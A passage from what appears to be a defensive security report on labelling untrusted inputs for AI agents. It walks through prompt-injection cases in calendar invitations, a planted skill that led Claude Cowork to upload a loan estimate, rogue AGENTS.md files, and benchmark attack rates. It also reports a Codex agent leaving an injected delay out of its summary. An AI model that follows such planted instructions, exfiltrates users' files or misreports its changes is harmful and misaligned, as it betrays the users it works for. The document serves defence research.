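| Field | Who can write it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description, location | The organiser, and guests if the organiser lets them edit | U |
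| Start and end time | The same people | U, though a program can check that the value is a time |
| Organiser | The organiser chooses the name; the service may verify the address | U for the name, T for a verified address |
| Attendees | The organiser lists them, and each attendee can reply | U |
| The user's own reply | The user, or someone acting for them | T if the user chose it |
| System timestamps | The user's calendar service | T if that service generated them |

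The two Gemini attacks used different text fields, so protecting only the title would have left the description open to attack. Most calendars also accept any text in the location field, even though it looks more structured. Calendar files sent by email need extra care because the sender's software can also fill in the organiser and timestamps.

Even the trusted fields can carry an outsider's influence. When an organiser edits an event, the user's calendar service accurately records the time of the change. But if the user tells the agent to deal with "whichever meeting changed last", the organiser can choose the meeting by editing it. This is an implicit flow. Similarly, if an agent accepts an invitation for the user because of something in the description, the organiser has influenced the reply, so it should be U.

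Labeling each field of an event separately could avoid much of the over-tainting that a single label causes. To answer "Am I free at three on Thursday?", an agent needs only times and replies. A program can check that these have the right form and pass them, without any prose, to the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next action. A stranger could still send a fake event that makes the user look busy, but couldn't use it to give the planner an instruction.

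### Accepted, recurring and shared events

Accepting an invitation tells the organiser that the user plans to attend. At most, it endorses the event's time as it stood when the user accepted. It should not change the label of the title or description, which the user may not have read.

Acceptance still helps the agent choose between events. If the agent in the Downloads example considered only events that the user had personally accepted, it would ignore a stranger's imitation of Thursday's meeting. The text of the real meeting would still be U, however.

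Nassi and colleagues note that a sender who has already been in touch by email or calendar may count as known, so replying to one harmless invitation might help the sender's next one reach the calendar. "Known" in this setting refers to past contact, and an attacker who takes over a colleague's account inherits that contact history.

Accepting a recurring meeting becomes a weaker signal over time. Someone who accepted a weekly meeting in January may find a new description in November, often without being asked to accept again. A program could save the version the user accepted and drop the endorsement whenever the organiser changes the time. It would also need to label each occurrence separately, because an organiser can edit just one week's meeting.

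On a shared calendar, an event's label should start with everyone who has permission to edit it. For a team of ten, that means at least ten possible writers, and under the rule David C quotes, the agent would keep only the privileges all ten share. An edit history could narrow the label to the people who changed the event. Without one, the organiser's name is weak evidence of who wrote the current text.

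### Malicious invitations in 2026

Criminals sent far more malicious invitations in 2026 than before, mostly to trick people into entering a password or installing malware. Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, gives figures from two email security companies. Check Point counted a few thousand such emails in April, over 118,000 in September and over 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. Sublime Security counted 1,426% more in the first half of September than in all of August. Its count rose about 33,000% from May to September, or roughly 330-fold, according to TechSpot's *The calendar invite is the new phishing vector*.

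Both companies sell protection against these attacks and count what their own systems detect, so their figures don't show how common the attacks are across calendars in general. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft 365 Calendar Phishing Targets 40,000 Organizations* (2026) describes fake invitations sent to more than 40,000 organisations. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes a campaign that combined calendar invitations with a Microsoft sign-in redirect to deliver malware.

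These counts cover phishing aimed at people and don't measure how many invitations contain instructions for an agent. They do show that attackers can send malicious invitations at scale and at very little cost. An agent might also fall for an invitation written for a person. If a fake event announces an overdue bill, and the user has told the agent to "deal with anything urgent this week", the agent may follow the payment link.

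Email filters don't necessarily protect the calendar. Sublime Security's *5 email security trends from 2025* explains that major email providers, by default, add an invitation's event to the calendar even when a security product catches the message. Fortra, another security company, found that in one campaign the event and its reminders stayed on the calendar unless someone permanently deleted the message. In effect, the filter labels the email as malicious, but the calendar event doesn't carry that label, so an agent that later reads the event sees an ordinary meeting.

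Criminals have also begun to write instructions for AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud campaign that Sublime observed on October 22, 2026. The emails asked financial controllers to pay about $88,000 and included instructions for any AI agent that read the inbox. Although this attack used email, an agent that manages both email and a calendar would read calendar invitations in the same context.

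## Local files: the Claude Cowork folder case

Unlike a calendar invitation, which names an organiser, a file on the user's disk may give no sign of who wrote it, and people tend to think of everything there as theirs. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor tested Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on files in a folder the user selects. One document from an outsider was enough to make Cowork send a confidential file to a stranger's account.

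### How the file left the folder

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview on January 12, and PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days later. In the demonstration, a user connects Cowork to a folder of property documents, including appraisals and loan estimates. The user also uploads a document that looks like a "skill", the kind of file people share online to teach Claude how to do a certain type of task. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, Cowork follows instructions in the document and uploads a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account, without ever asking for approval. The estimate contains financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

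| Stage | What happened | What labels would have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Cowork opened the outside document | Untrusted (U), not secret |
| Context | The document's text reached the model that chose the next action | U from then on |
| Sink | The model ran a command that uploads a file | An action chosen under U, applied to a secret file |
| Destination | Anthropic's own servers, but the attacker's account | A reader the user never permitted |

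The request also contained an explicit flow, because Cowork copied the attacker's API key into it from the document. An API key identifies the account making a request, so the request needed this one to reach the attacker's account. The model may never have read the loan estimate, since an upload command can send a file straight from the disk. A program that labelled only the model's context could therefore have missed this secret, which is one reason to keep labels with the files themselves, as Flowsh and Agent-Warden do (a later section describes both).

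Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's real one. The virtual machine had access to the selected folder and little else on the disk, and it could contact only a short list of internet addresses. The list included Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models, because Cowork needs it to work. The network check compared the upload's destination with the list and allowed it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the sandbox worked perfectly and that the data was still exfiltrated.

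PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for the main demonstration. In another test, the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records after a user building an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so the tests show that the attack was possible with both models but not how often it would have worked.

### The earlier disclosure and the fix

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same route about three months earlier, in the Claude chat application. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a document that led Claude to save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it to an attacker's account. He reported this to Anthropic on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope because it considered the issue a matter of model safety. Five days later, the company confirmed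 that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account, but the gap was still open when Cowork launched.

After PromptArmor published its findings, Anthropic at first emphasised that users should monitor the agent (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). It then confirmed that it would update the virtual machine. The eventual fix is close to Rehberger's suggestion. A proxy inside the virtual machine now inspects outgoing requests and passes them to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects any key that came from a document. InfoQ (2026) reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had made the change.

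The proxy in effect checks a credential's provenance. It has to run on the user's side because, as Anthropic explains, its servers can't tell a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. The company also now treats allowing an address as allowing every function available there. Its own API, for example, let callers store files in any account whose key they supplied.

Confidentiality labels would have had the same problem. Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic receives the text of every file that Cowork reads, and a label for the loan estimate would have to list Anthropic as a permitted reader. A program that identified readers by address would then approve the upload. Only the account distinguished the attack from normal use, so a label check has to distinguish between accounts.

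The fix closes one way out of the folder, but the model can still follow instructions in an outsider's document. Anthropic accepts that a compromised agent could still damage whatever is in the folder. To reduce that risk, Cowork offers limited access options, including read-only and a mode that allows changes but no deletions.

### Asking users to notice

When Cowork launched, Anthropic's help page advised users to keep sensitive files, such as financial documents, away from it and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Simon Willison (2026) thought the second piece of advice was unfair to people who don't program, though he otherwise liked the product and credited Anthropic with being honest about the danger. PromptArmor agreed with his objection and gave it as one reason for going public.

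The demonstration supports his point. A user could have seen the upload by expanding the details of a running command, but would then have had to read the command and realise that the key in it belonged to someone else. The address would have looked reassuring because it was Anthropic's. By the time anyone worked this out, the file would probably have been uploaded.

Asking for approval before each command would not have helped much either. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Many of those approvals were presumably correct, so 93% isn't an error rate. But these users were mostly developers, who can read a command. Anthropic now argues that a product for office workers needs a fixed boundary because its users shouldn't have to judge such commands, which comes close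 to conceding Willison's point.

### Who wrote the files on a disk

A file's location shows where somebody put it, not who wrote it. The operating system's owner field is no better evidence of authorship, because it records the account that saved the file. If a user's browser saves a stranger's PDF, the user becomes its owner.

Windows and macOS mark many downloaded files as having come from the internet and use the mark to warn people before a program runs. The mark is a primitive integrity label, but it doesn't identify the author, and it can disappear when someone copies the file to another disk or unpacks an archive.

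A file's location can also mislead, because a folder may contain a symbolic link, an entry that points to a file somewhere else. Anthropic warns that a program must follow the link before checking whether the agent may open the path, or the agent could reach files outside the folder the user chose.

The labels below are starting points for a personal agent that trusts only its user and developer.

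| Kind of file | Who could have written it | Integrity | What could narrow the set of writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the user wrote | The user, and the authors of any pasted text or template | T for what the user typed, U for the rest | An editing history |
| Downloads | The website, its contributors, or any page that triggered a download | U | The address the browser recorded |
| Email attachments | The sender, and anyone who worked on the file earlier | U | A verified sender address |
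| Synced and shared folders | Everyone with permission to edit, on any connected device | U unless only the user has access | A version history with names |
| Files the agent wrote | Everyone whose text was in the agent's context | The join of those labels | A log of what the agent had read |
| File names and metadata | Whoever named or made the file, often the sender | U | Values that the user's own computer set |

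Files the agent wrote are the easiest to mislabel. Suppose Cowork summarises ten of the user's notes and one downloaded report, then saves the summary in the same folder. The summary should be U, because

T ⊔ U = U

but the operating system lists the user as its owner and there is no download mark. A week later it looks like any other note. Anthropic expects this kind of persistence to become a bigger problem, as agents reload more and more material at the start of each session, including their memory and the folders they work in. It gives a similar warning about an agent that trusts a second agent's report more than the text behind it.

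The label on a shared file, like the label on a recurring meeting, should apply to only one version, because a sync program can deliver a colleague's changes after the agent has checked the file.

An agent usually lists a folder before it opens any files, which puts the file names in its context. An outsider's text can therefore reach the model through the name of a file that the agent never opens. Metadata such as the "author" field of an office document doesn't prove where the file came from, because anyone can type a name into it.

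If every file on a disk is U, a strict rule stops an agent from doing anything useful there. To avoid this over-tainting, the rule can let the agent sort and rename files under U, which the user can undo, but require T or a confirmation before it deletes a file or sends one out. The access mode without deletions is a crude version of this rule.

### Files that agents obey by design

An agent should treat most files as information, but some exist to give it instructions. AGENTS.md is a plain text file in which programmers tell coding agents how to work on a project. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex read it when they start in a folder. Claude Code reads its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md, and since September 2026 has read AGENTS.md in folders that have no CLAUDE.md.

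In October 2026, one of these files turned up in someone's downloads folder. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, and Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, covered the story on October 26. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) followed a day later. The coverage is all based on one piece of research, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, which Gal Weizman and Omer Samet published on October 22, so the articles don't independently confirm the story.

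Forever's agent-monitoring software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a package already known to be malicious. Forever's researchers traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. Nobody knew how the file had got there. The researchers built a web page that saved a file to that folder without a click, with a name and contents set by the page. The customer's file could have arrived this way, but the demonstration doesn't establish that it did.

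They then tested how reliably agents would follow such a file. By Markovic's account, Codex ran the attacker's package in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. Codex also changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in unrelated folders would run the attacker's command too. Claude Code needed a different attack, in which a planted CLAUDE.md led it to change a setting so that it sent its requests, with the user's login token, to the attacker's server. This attack worked about half the time.

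About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in Downloads. These customers are companies that pay to have their agents monitored, so the share elsewhere could be quite different.

An instruction file needs stricter provenance than an ordinary document because the model's usual defence doesn't apply to it. A well-trained model ignores commands in a PDF that are unrelated to the task, but it correctly follows AGENTS.md because the user has delegated authority to files of that kind. The file also loads automatically in each session, whether or not the user knows it is there. An agent can read a PDF of unknown origin under the label U and still do useful work with it. If it can't establish who wrote an instruction file, it should not load the file as instructions, and should at most show it to the user as a document.

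Forever seems too pessimistic in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents behaved as designed. The companies can change the design. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there, and that trust extends to files that arrive later. An agent could instead store a fingerprint of the instruction file the user approved and ask for approval again when the file changes or a new one appears. It could also refuse any instruction file with a download mark.

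Anthropic has fixed a related weakness in Claude Code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports of attacks that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest, Claude Code read a project's settings while starting up and ran a command that an attacker had put there. Claude Code now waits until the user has agreed to trust the folder before it processes such settings. This protects someone opening a stranger's project for the first time, but it doesn't protect against a file that a web page adds to the folder a month later.

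Being in a location that only the user controls isn't enough to show that a file can be trusted. Security researchers at NVIDIA showed that a compromised software library could write an AGENTS.md file into the user's project when it detected Codex. The file led Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk of using a compromised library. That is fair for the initial break-in, since the library can already run code, but the delay is now in the user's source code and would stay there after the user removed the library.

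The stricter rule should cover other kinds of files too. Google Cloud groups the files that endanger developers by whether they execute commands, instruct an agent, connect it to outside services or extend it with new abilities. The "skill" in PromptArmor's demonstration was an instruction file, and the user had asked Cowork to apply it. Under OpenAI's rules on delegation, that request would have given the skill authority over how to analyse property documents, but not authority to send one of them to somebody else.

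### Attack rates in file-system tasks

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) contains the largest set of measurements for agents that manage files. The benchmark simulates more than 50 environments in 14 fields of work. In the file-system field, agents work on a simulated Linux system, where they read, edit and delete files, check permissions, run commands and sometimes use email or Slack. This field has 200 ordinary tasks, such as changing a port number in a settings file or deleting old keys. In 63 of them, the agent has to ask permission before a sensitive step.

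The researchers tested indirect attacks, which a third party plants where the agent will encounter them during a legitimate task, and direct attacks, in which the user asks the agent to do harm, often under a pretext such as a compliance audit. The file-system field has 200 direct attacks in nine risk categories, the largest of which covers stolen credentials and intercepted messages. An automated attacker developed each attack against GPT-5.1 in up to ten rounds, and the researchers then replayed the successful ones against other agents. After each attack, a program checked the state of the environment to determine whether it had worked.

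| Agent software | Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 37.5% | 84.0% | 85.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 44.3% | 83.6% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.6% | 22.6% | 78.6% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 73.5% | 87.0% |
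| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 24.8% | 52.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 20.0% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.1% | 82.9% | 57.6% |

GPT-5.2 appears twice, once in OpenAI's software and once in OpenClaw. Moving it to OpenClaw cut successful indirect attacks from 44.3% to 20.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks it completed barely changed. The program around the model can evidently make attacks much less successful with little effect on ordinary work. That is encouraging for taint tracking, though this comparison did not test it. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of successful indirect attacks, but it completed only about half of the ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed simply because the agent often fails to finish tasks.

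The comparison between companies is less reliable because attacks developed against GPT-5.1 may work better on other OpenAI models than on Claude. Chen and colleagues report such a pattern in another of their fields. An attacker who prepared for Claude would probably succeed more than 17.6% of the time. The indirect rates also don't measure the danger of a malicious file alone, because the benchmark's third parties could tamper with tool descriptions and skills as well as content.

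Agents seem to follow a file more readily when its purpose is to instruct them. Across all 14 fields, attacks placed in skills, which are instruction files, succeeded 83.3% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 26.7% for attacks placed in the environment, such as emails and other files. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rates were 27.8% and 19.7%.

Newer models resist attacks better on at least some tests. Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and that the rate rose to 5 or 6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A folder gives an outsider many attempts, since each download or attachment can contain an attack.

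### Secret and untrusted files in one folder

PromptArmor's folder and the uploaded document needed opposite kinds of protection. The loan estimate was secret, and the danger was that it would reach the wrong reader. The skill contained nothing worth stealing, and the danger was that it would influence the agent. If only the user and the lender may read the estimate, and anyone may read the skill, then a session that uses both has these labels:

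integrity: T ⊔ U = U
permitted readers: {user, lender} ∩ {anyone} = {user, lender}

The upload breaks two rules. It is a consequential action chosen under U, and its recipient is not a permitted reader. Either rule would have stopped it, provided the program identified the recipient by account.

Other attacks break only one of the rules. If an outsider's document leads the agent to delete the loan estimate, no data goes to anyone, so only the integrity label can help. In February 2026, Anthropic ran an exercise on its own staff in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt to run in Claude Code. One step, placed among routine ones, sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Integrity labels would not have stopped this in a system that labels every user message T, because the instructions came from the user. A confidentiality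 label on the credentials file would still have blocked the transfer, because the outside address was not a permitted reader.

The simplest precaution is to keep downloaded files apart from private ones. A user can have the agent examine a downloaded document in a session with no access to private files, and connect the private folder only for tasks that don't need the download. Anthropic's original advice to withhold sensitive files has the same effect, but it rules out much of what people would want such an agent for. Neither precaution allows tasks that need both kinds of file at once, such as comparing a lender's offer with one's own accounts.

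For a task like that, the agent could read both files and write its comparison in the folder. The comparison would be secret and untrusted, and sending it anywhere would need the user's consent. The request should name the file and the account that will receive it, for example "Send loan comparison to your broker's address?", so that an ordinary user can answer without reading a command.

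## Web pages and screens: the RedTeamCUA and VPI-Bench tests

Most files have one main author, but a web page can combine text from the site's owner, its users and its advertisers. An agent that reads the page may also control the user's own computer. In 2025, two groups of researchers built controlled tests and found that an outsider's text on a web page could often make an agent do harm on the machine it was using.

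### RedTeamCUA: from a forum post to the local machine

Earlier web tests, such as WASP (also covered in the section on PRUDENTIA), tested only the browser. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) combined a browser with a whole operating system. The agent works in a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The machine's browser connects to private copies of a forum, a workplace chat service called RocketChat and a file-sharing service called OwnCloud.

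The benchmark pairs 9 ordinary tasks, such as installing software by following advice found online, with 24 harmful goals. Each pair has four variants, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the attack can be in plain language or code:

9 × 24 × 4 = 864 cases

The attacker can write only where a site normally lets people add content, such as a comment, a chat message or a shared file. They can't see the user's request, so they have to guess what a reader of that page will want. The benchmark covers only cases where the guess is right, so its success rates would be too high as an estimate for an attacker who posts at random.

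Some of the harmful goals are to damage data, for example by deleting system files. Others are to disrupt the machine, for example by filling its disk. The rest are to copy a local file and send it out through one of the websites.

A program checked whether the agent had completed the harmful action, and a language model judged from the record whether it had attempted it. The researchers started each agent on the page with the attack, so that an agent which couldn't find the page would not appear to have resisted. They ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. These are the 2025 results, for models released in 2024 and early 2025:

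| Agent | Attempted the harmful action | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| OpenAI's Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, user stops the attack when asked | 14.1% | 7.6% |

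The gap between attempts and completions was largest for theft. GPT-4o tried to steal a file in 88% of the forum cases but never succeeded. No agent completed a theft through the forum or OwnCloud, where sending a file out took more steps than in a chat. So some of the low completion rates reflect the agents' lack of skill rather than resistance to the attack.

The two rows for Operator differ only in the user's behaviour. Operator asks for confirmation before important actions and separately checks for injections. The lower rate assumes that the user stops the attack every time Operator asks. Many real users would probably do worse, given how readily Claude Code users approved permission requests.

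Liao and colleagues also ran 50 of the cases from start to finish, so the agent had to find the page by itself. They later added newer models, most recently Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In the table, "lacked the skill" means the agent didn't reach the page or couldn't finish the harmful action.

| Agent | Lacked the skill | Recognised the attack | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, with checks | 6 | 0 | 5 of 50 (10%) |
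| Operator, user approves everything | 13 | 0 | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 0 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 0 | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The remaining runs ended differently, for example with the agent ignoring the text or a check stopping it. The percentages are high partly because the researchers chose the 50 cases where attacks had worked best. When they started Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the malicious page, all 50 attacks succeeded.

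Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 both have an attack success rate of 50%, but for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got lost or couldn't finish, while Opus 4.6 recognised half of the attacks and carried out all the others. Up to Opus 4.5, the Claude models mostly became more dangerous to use as they became more capable, because they could complete more of what an attacker asked.

The attacks did not stop the agents from doing the user's own task, so a user who got the software they wanted might not notice what else the agent had done. Extra defences did not help much, and the best detector the researchers tried found only 30% of the injections.

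### VPI-Bench: attacks in plain view

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that appear on the screen as readable text, which they call visual prompt injection. A person looking at the page would usually notice the text, but in their threat model the user has handed over the task and isn't watching. The attacker doesn't know what the user asked for or how the agent works, and doesn't need to break into the website. The text is also in the page's code, so it reaches agents that read the code instead of a screenshot.

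VPI-Bench has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In about 72% of them, the harmful task requires access to the local machine. For example, the agent might have to find a file with the user's bank details and copy them into a form. Three language models voted on whether the agent had attempted and completed the task. Their majority vote matched human judgements 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

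The table gives the 2025 rates for attempts, followed by those for completions.

| Platform | How the attack arrived | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | GPT-5, browser only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pop-up advertisement | 47.8% / 31.7% | 5.6% / 4.4% | 100% / 96.5% |
| Booking.com | Pop-up advertisement | 59.4% / 36.7% | 17.8% / 12.2% | 100% / 84.2% |
| BBC News | Pop-up advertisement | 19.4% / 16.7% | 1.1% / 0% | 100% / 96.5% |
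| Messenger | Chat message | 59.0% / 46.2% | 53.9% / 51.3% | 80.0% / 76.7% |
| Email | Email | 38.5% / 37.2% | 46.2% / 44.9% | 56.7% / 50.0% |

Only the two Claude columns measure harm to the local machine, because the browser-only agents had no access to it. Those agents could still use a Google Drive account that stood in for the user's.

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower Claude rates to protections in Anthropic's computer-use software. As evidence, they cite attack success rates that often reached 100% against agents in browser-only software without those protections, even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Amazon. But the two kinds of agent faced different cases, and on Messenger, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded less often in the browser-only software (16.7%) than in Anthropic's (46.2%). Messenger had only 23 cases in total, so its rates are imprecise.

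The pop-up results may also be weak evidence about ordinary attackers. Anyone can send an email, but an attacker would need an advertising network to carry a pop-up on the BBC's site. Liao and colleagues left pop-ups out of their own test because they considered that degree of control unrealistic. The Messenger and email results are better evidence about an attacker with no special access. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted almost every attack on Amazon and the BBC, but about half of the attacks in messages and emails succeeded against it.

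In both studies, agents were more likely to follow an instruction that fitted its context. In RedTeamCUA, attacks worked best in RocketChat, perhaps because models treat direct messages as more trustworthy than forum comments. In VPI-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the harmful task 97% of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, but only 17% when asked for a summary. The email would get the same integrity label in both cases, because the same stranger wrote it.

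### Injection rates in 2026

Newer models resist these attacks much better. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives much lower rates. In its computer-use test, Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios it had already trained on. The browser test has 110 scenarios with 10 attempts at each, using attacks that testers first developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

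| Model | Computer use: successful attempts | Computer use: scenarios with a success | Browser: successful attempts | Browser with "auto mode" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.28% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 6.04% | 0.09% |

All four models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned before acting. The first three columns give results without additional safeguards. Auto mode checks tool outputs for signs of injection and blocks actions that look dangerous.

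The models in this table can be compared because they faced the same attacks. In the computer-use test, attacks succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5 out of 2,800 attempts, a difference Anthropic treats as noise. The February figures fit 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so that test may have used the same scenarios. If so, Anthropic's models improved a great deal in seven months.

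A better attacker could raise the rates again. When Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for coding tasks, the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 5 rose from 0.3% to 19.47% in the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic's card has no equivalent test for computer use.

The rates for Fable 5.1 also partly reflect earlier Claude models, because the product can pass a request to one of them when a classifier blocks it as potentially dangerous. Of the 29 successful browser attacks, 21 succeeded against those earlier models.

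Comparing companies is harder. VentureBeat found in mid-2026 that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent work. OpenAI had published one, for connectors to outside services, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI reported 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol in October, but on a different test, so the figure can't be compared with Anthropic's.

The best comparison comes from a Gray Swan benchmark that uses the same attacks on models from several companies. It has 37 scenarios covering coding, software tools and graphical interfaces. In the September results, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Attackers' success rates against most of the other models were between 24% and 53%. For graphical interfaces alone, the rate against Fable 5.1 was 4.1%.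 The conditions weren't identical, because Gray Swan ran the Claude models with blocking classifiers and tested the others through their public services.

Results from different editions of this benchmark aren't comparable. In July, The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%. Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%, but the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks by then.

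The September results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* for the newer model (September 22, 2026).

The high rates in RedTeamCUA and VPI-Bench therefore don't describe the best current models. But the newer rates aren't zero, so labels still matter. To apply them, the program around the model has to identify who wrote each part of what the agent sees.

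### Several authors on one page

Browsers already identify each page by its origin, which is roughly the site's address. The same-origin policy, a basic rule of browser security, stops one origin's scripts from reading another origin's pages. But an origin identifies only the site that delivered the content, and someone else may have written it.

Suppose an agent is on a shop's product page. The shop wrote the "Buy" button, and a customer wrote the review below it. The browser assigns both the same origin because they came from the shop's server. An advertisement may be in an embedded frame, which is a small page with its own origin inside the main page, but some sites insert advertisements directly into their own pages. A map in another frame comes from a map company and may include text from local business owners.

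With the label that records possible writers, the parts might look like this:

Buy button: {shop}
review: {shop, customer}
advertisement: {advertising network, advertiser}
map: {map company, business owners}

With the two-value label, all four would be U, so a rule requiring T would block every purchase. Labeling each one with its set of writers allows a more useful rule. A user who asks for a particular pair of glasses from this shop has accepted the shop as a source for the price and the button, but has not agreed to let the customer or the advertiser influence the purchase.

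To apply such a rule, the program has to tell the review from the button. The shop's database records which account posted the review, but web pages have no standard way to pass this to an agent. A program could use rules written for one shop's site to recognise its review section, but the next site may need different ones. The reliable boundary is therefore often the embedded frame, which separates the map from the shop's own content but leaves customer reviews mixed in with it.

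### What a screenshot loses

Even that boundary disappears when the agent works from a screenshot. The browser draws the page, its frames and any pop-ups into one grid of coloured dots, which has no record of where each dot came from. The whole image has to take the join of all the labels:

{shop} ∪ {customer} ∪ {advertising network, advertiser} ∪ {map company, business owners}

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a 2025 Microsoft study by Jones, Severi and colleagues, identifies this lack of provenance tracking as a basic flaw in how developers build such agents. It also points out that text in an image bypasses any filter that examines only the page's code.

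The browser could keep a map showing which origin drew each rectangle of the screen. A program could then cover up the advertisements before passing the image to the model, or show it only the part the task needs. This would reduce over-tainting, but it couldn't separate a customer's review from the shop's button, because both have the same origin. If the program passed on the whole image with the map attached, the model would still see everything, so its next action would need the taint label for the whole image.

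Screenshots also make the agent's actions harder to check. When an agent uses a software tool to send an email, the program receives the action, "send", and the recipient. When the agent clicks, the program may receive only a screen position, such as 640 across and 380 down, and has to work out whether that point is "Send" or "Cancel". A taint check can't protect a sink, such as sending an email, unless it can recognise which clicks trigger it.

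The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. Jones and colleagues describe another attack in which something on the page makes the agent mistake one control for another, so it misjudges what its click will do. Agents typically don't check that a button does what its label says. Querying the browser for the element at that position immediately before the click would help with both problems.

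An agent can avoid some of this by reading the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen's controls used by software for blind people. In RedTeamCUA, this could reduce successful attacks but could also make agents worse at the user's task. Another option is to commit to a plan before the agent sees the screen, as CaMeL-NOVA does (a later section explains how).

### Trust zones in agentic browsers

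*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, applies the idea of trust boundaries to browsers with built-in agents and divides such a browser into four trust zones. The chat context is the agent's conversation and working memory. The third-party servers are those of the company that runs the model. The browsing origins are the sites the user visits, which may hold private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites.

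Trail of Bits names four kinds of flow between these zones that can cause harm. It carried out the attacks in the table on real products, which it doesn't name. The table also lists ordinary uses, added here to show that legitimate tasks involve flows in the same directions.

| Direction | Trail of Bits' name | Ordinary use | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
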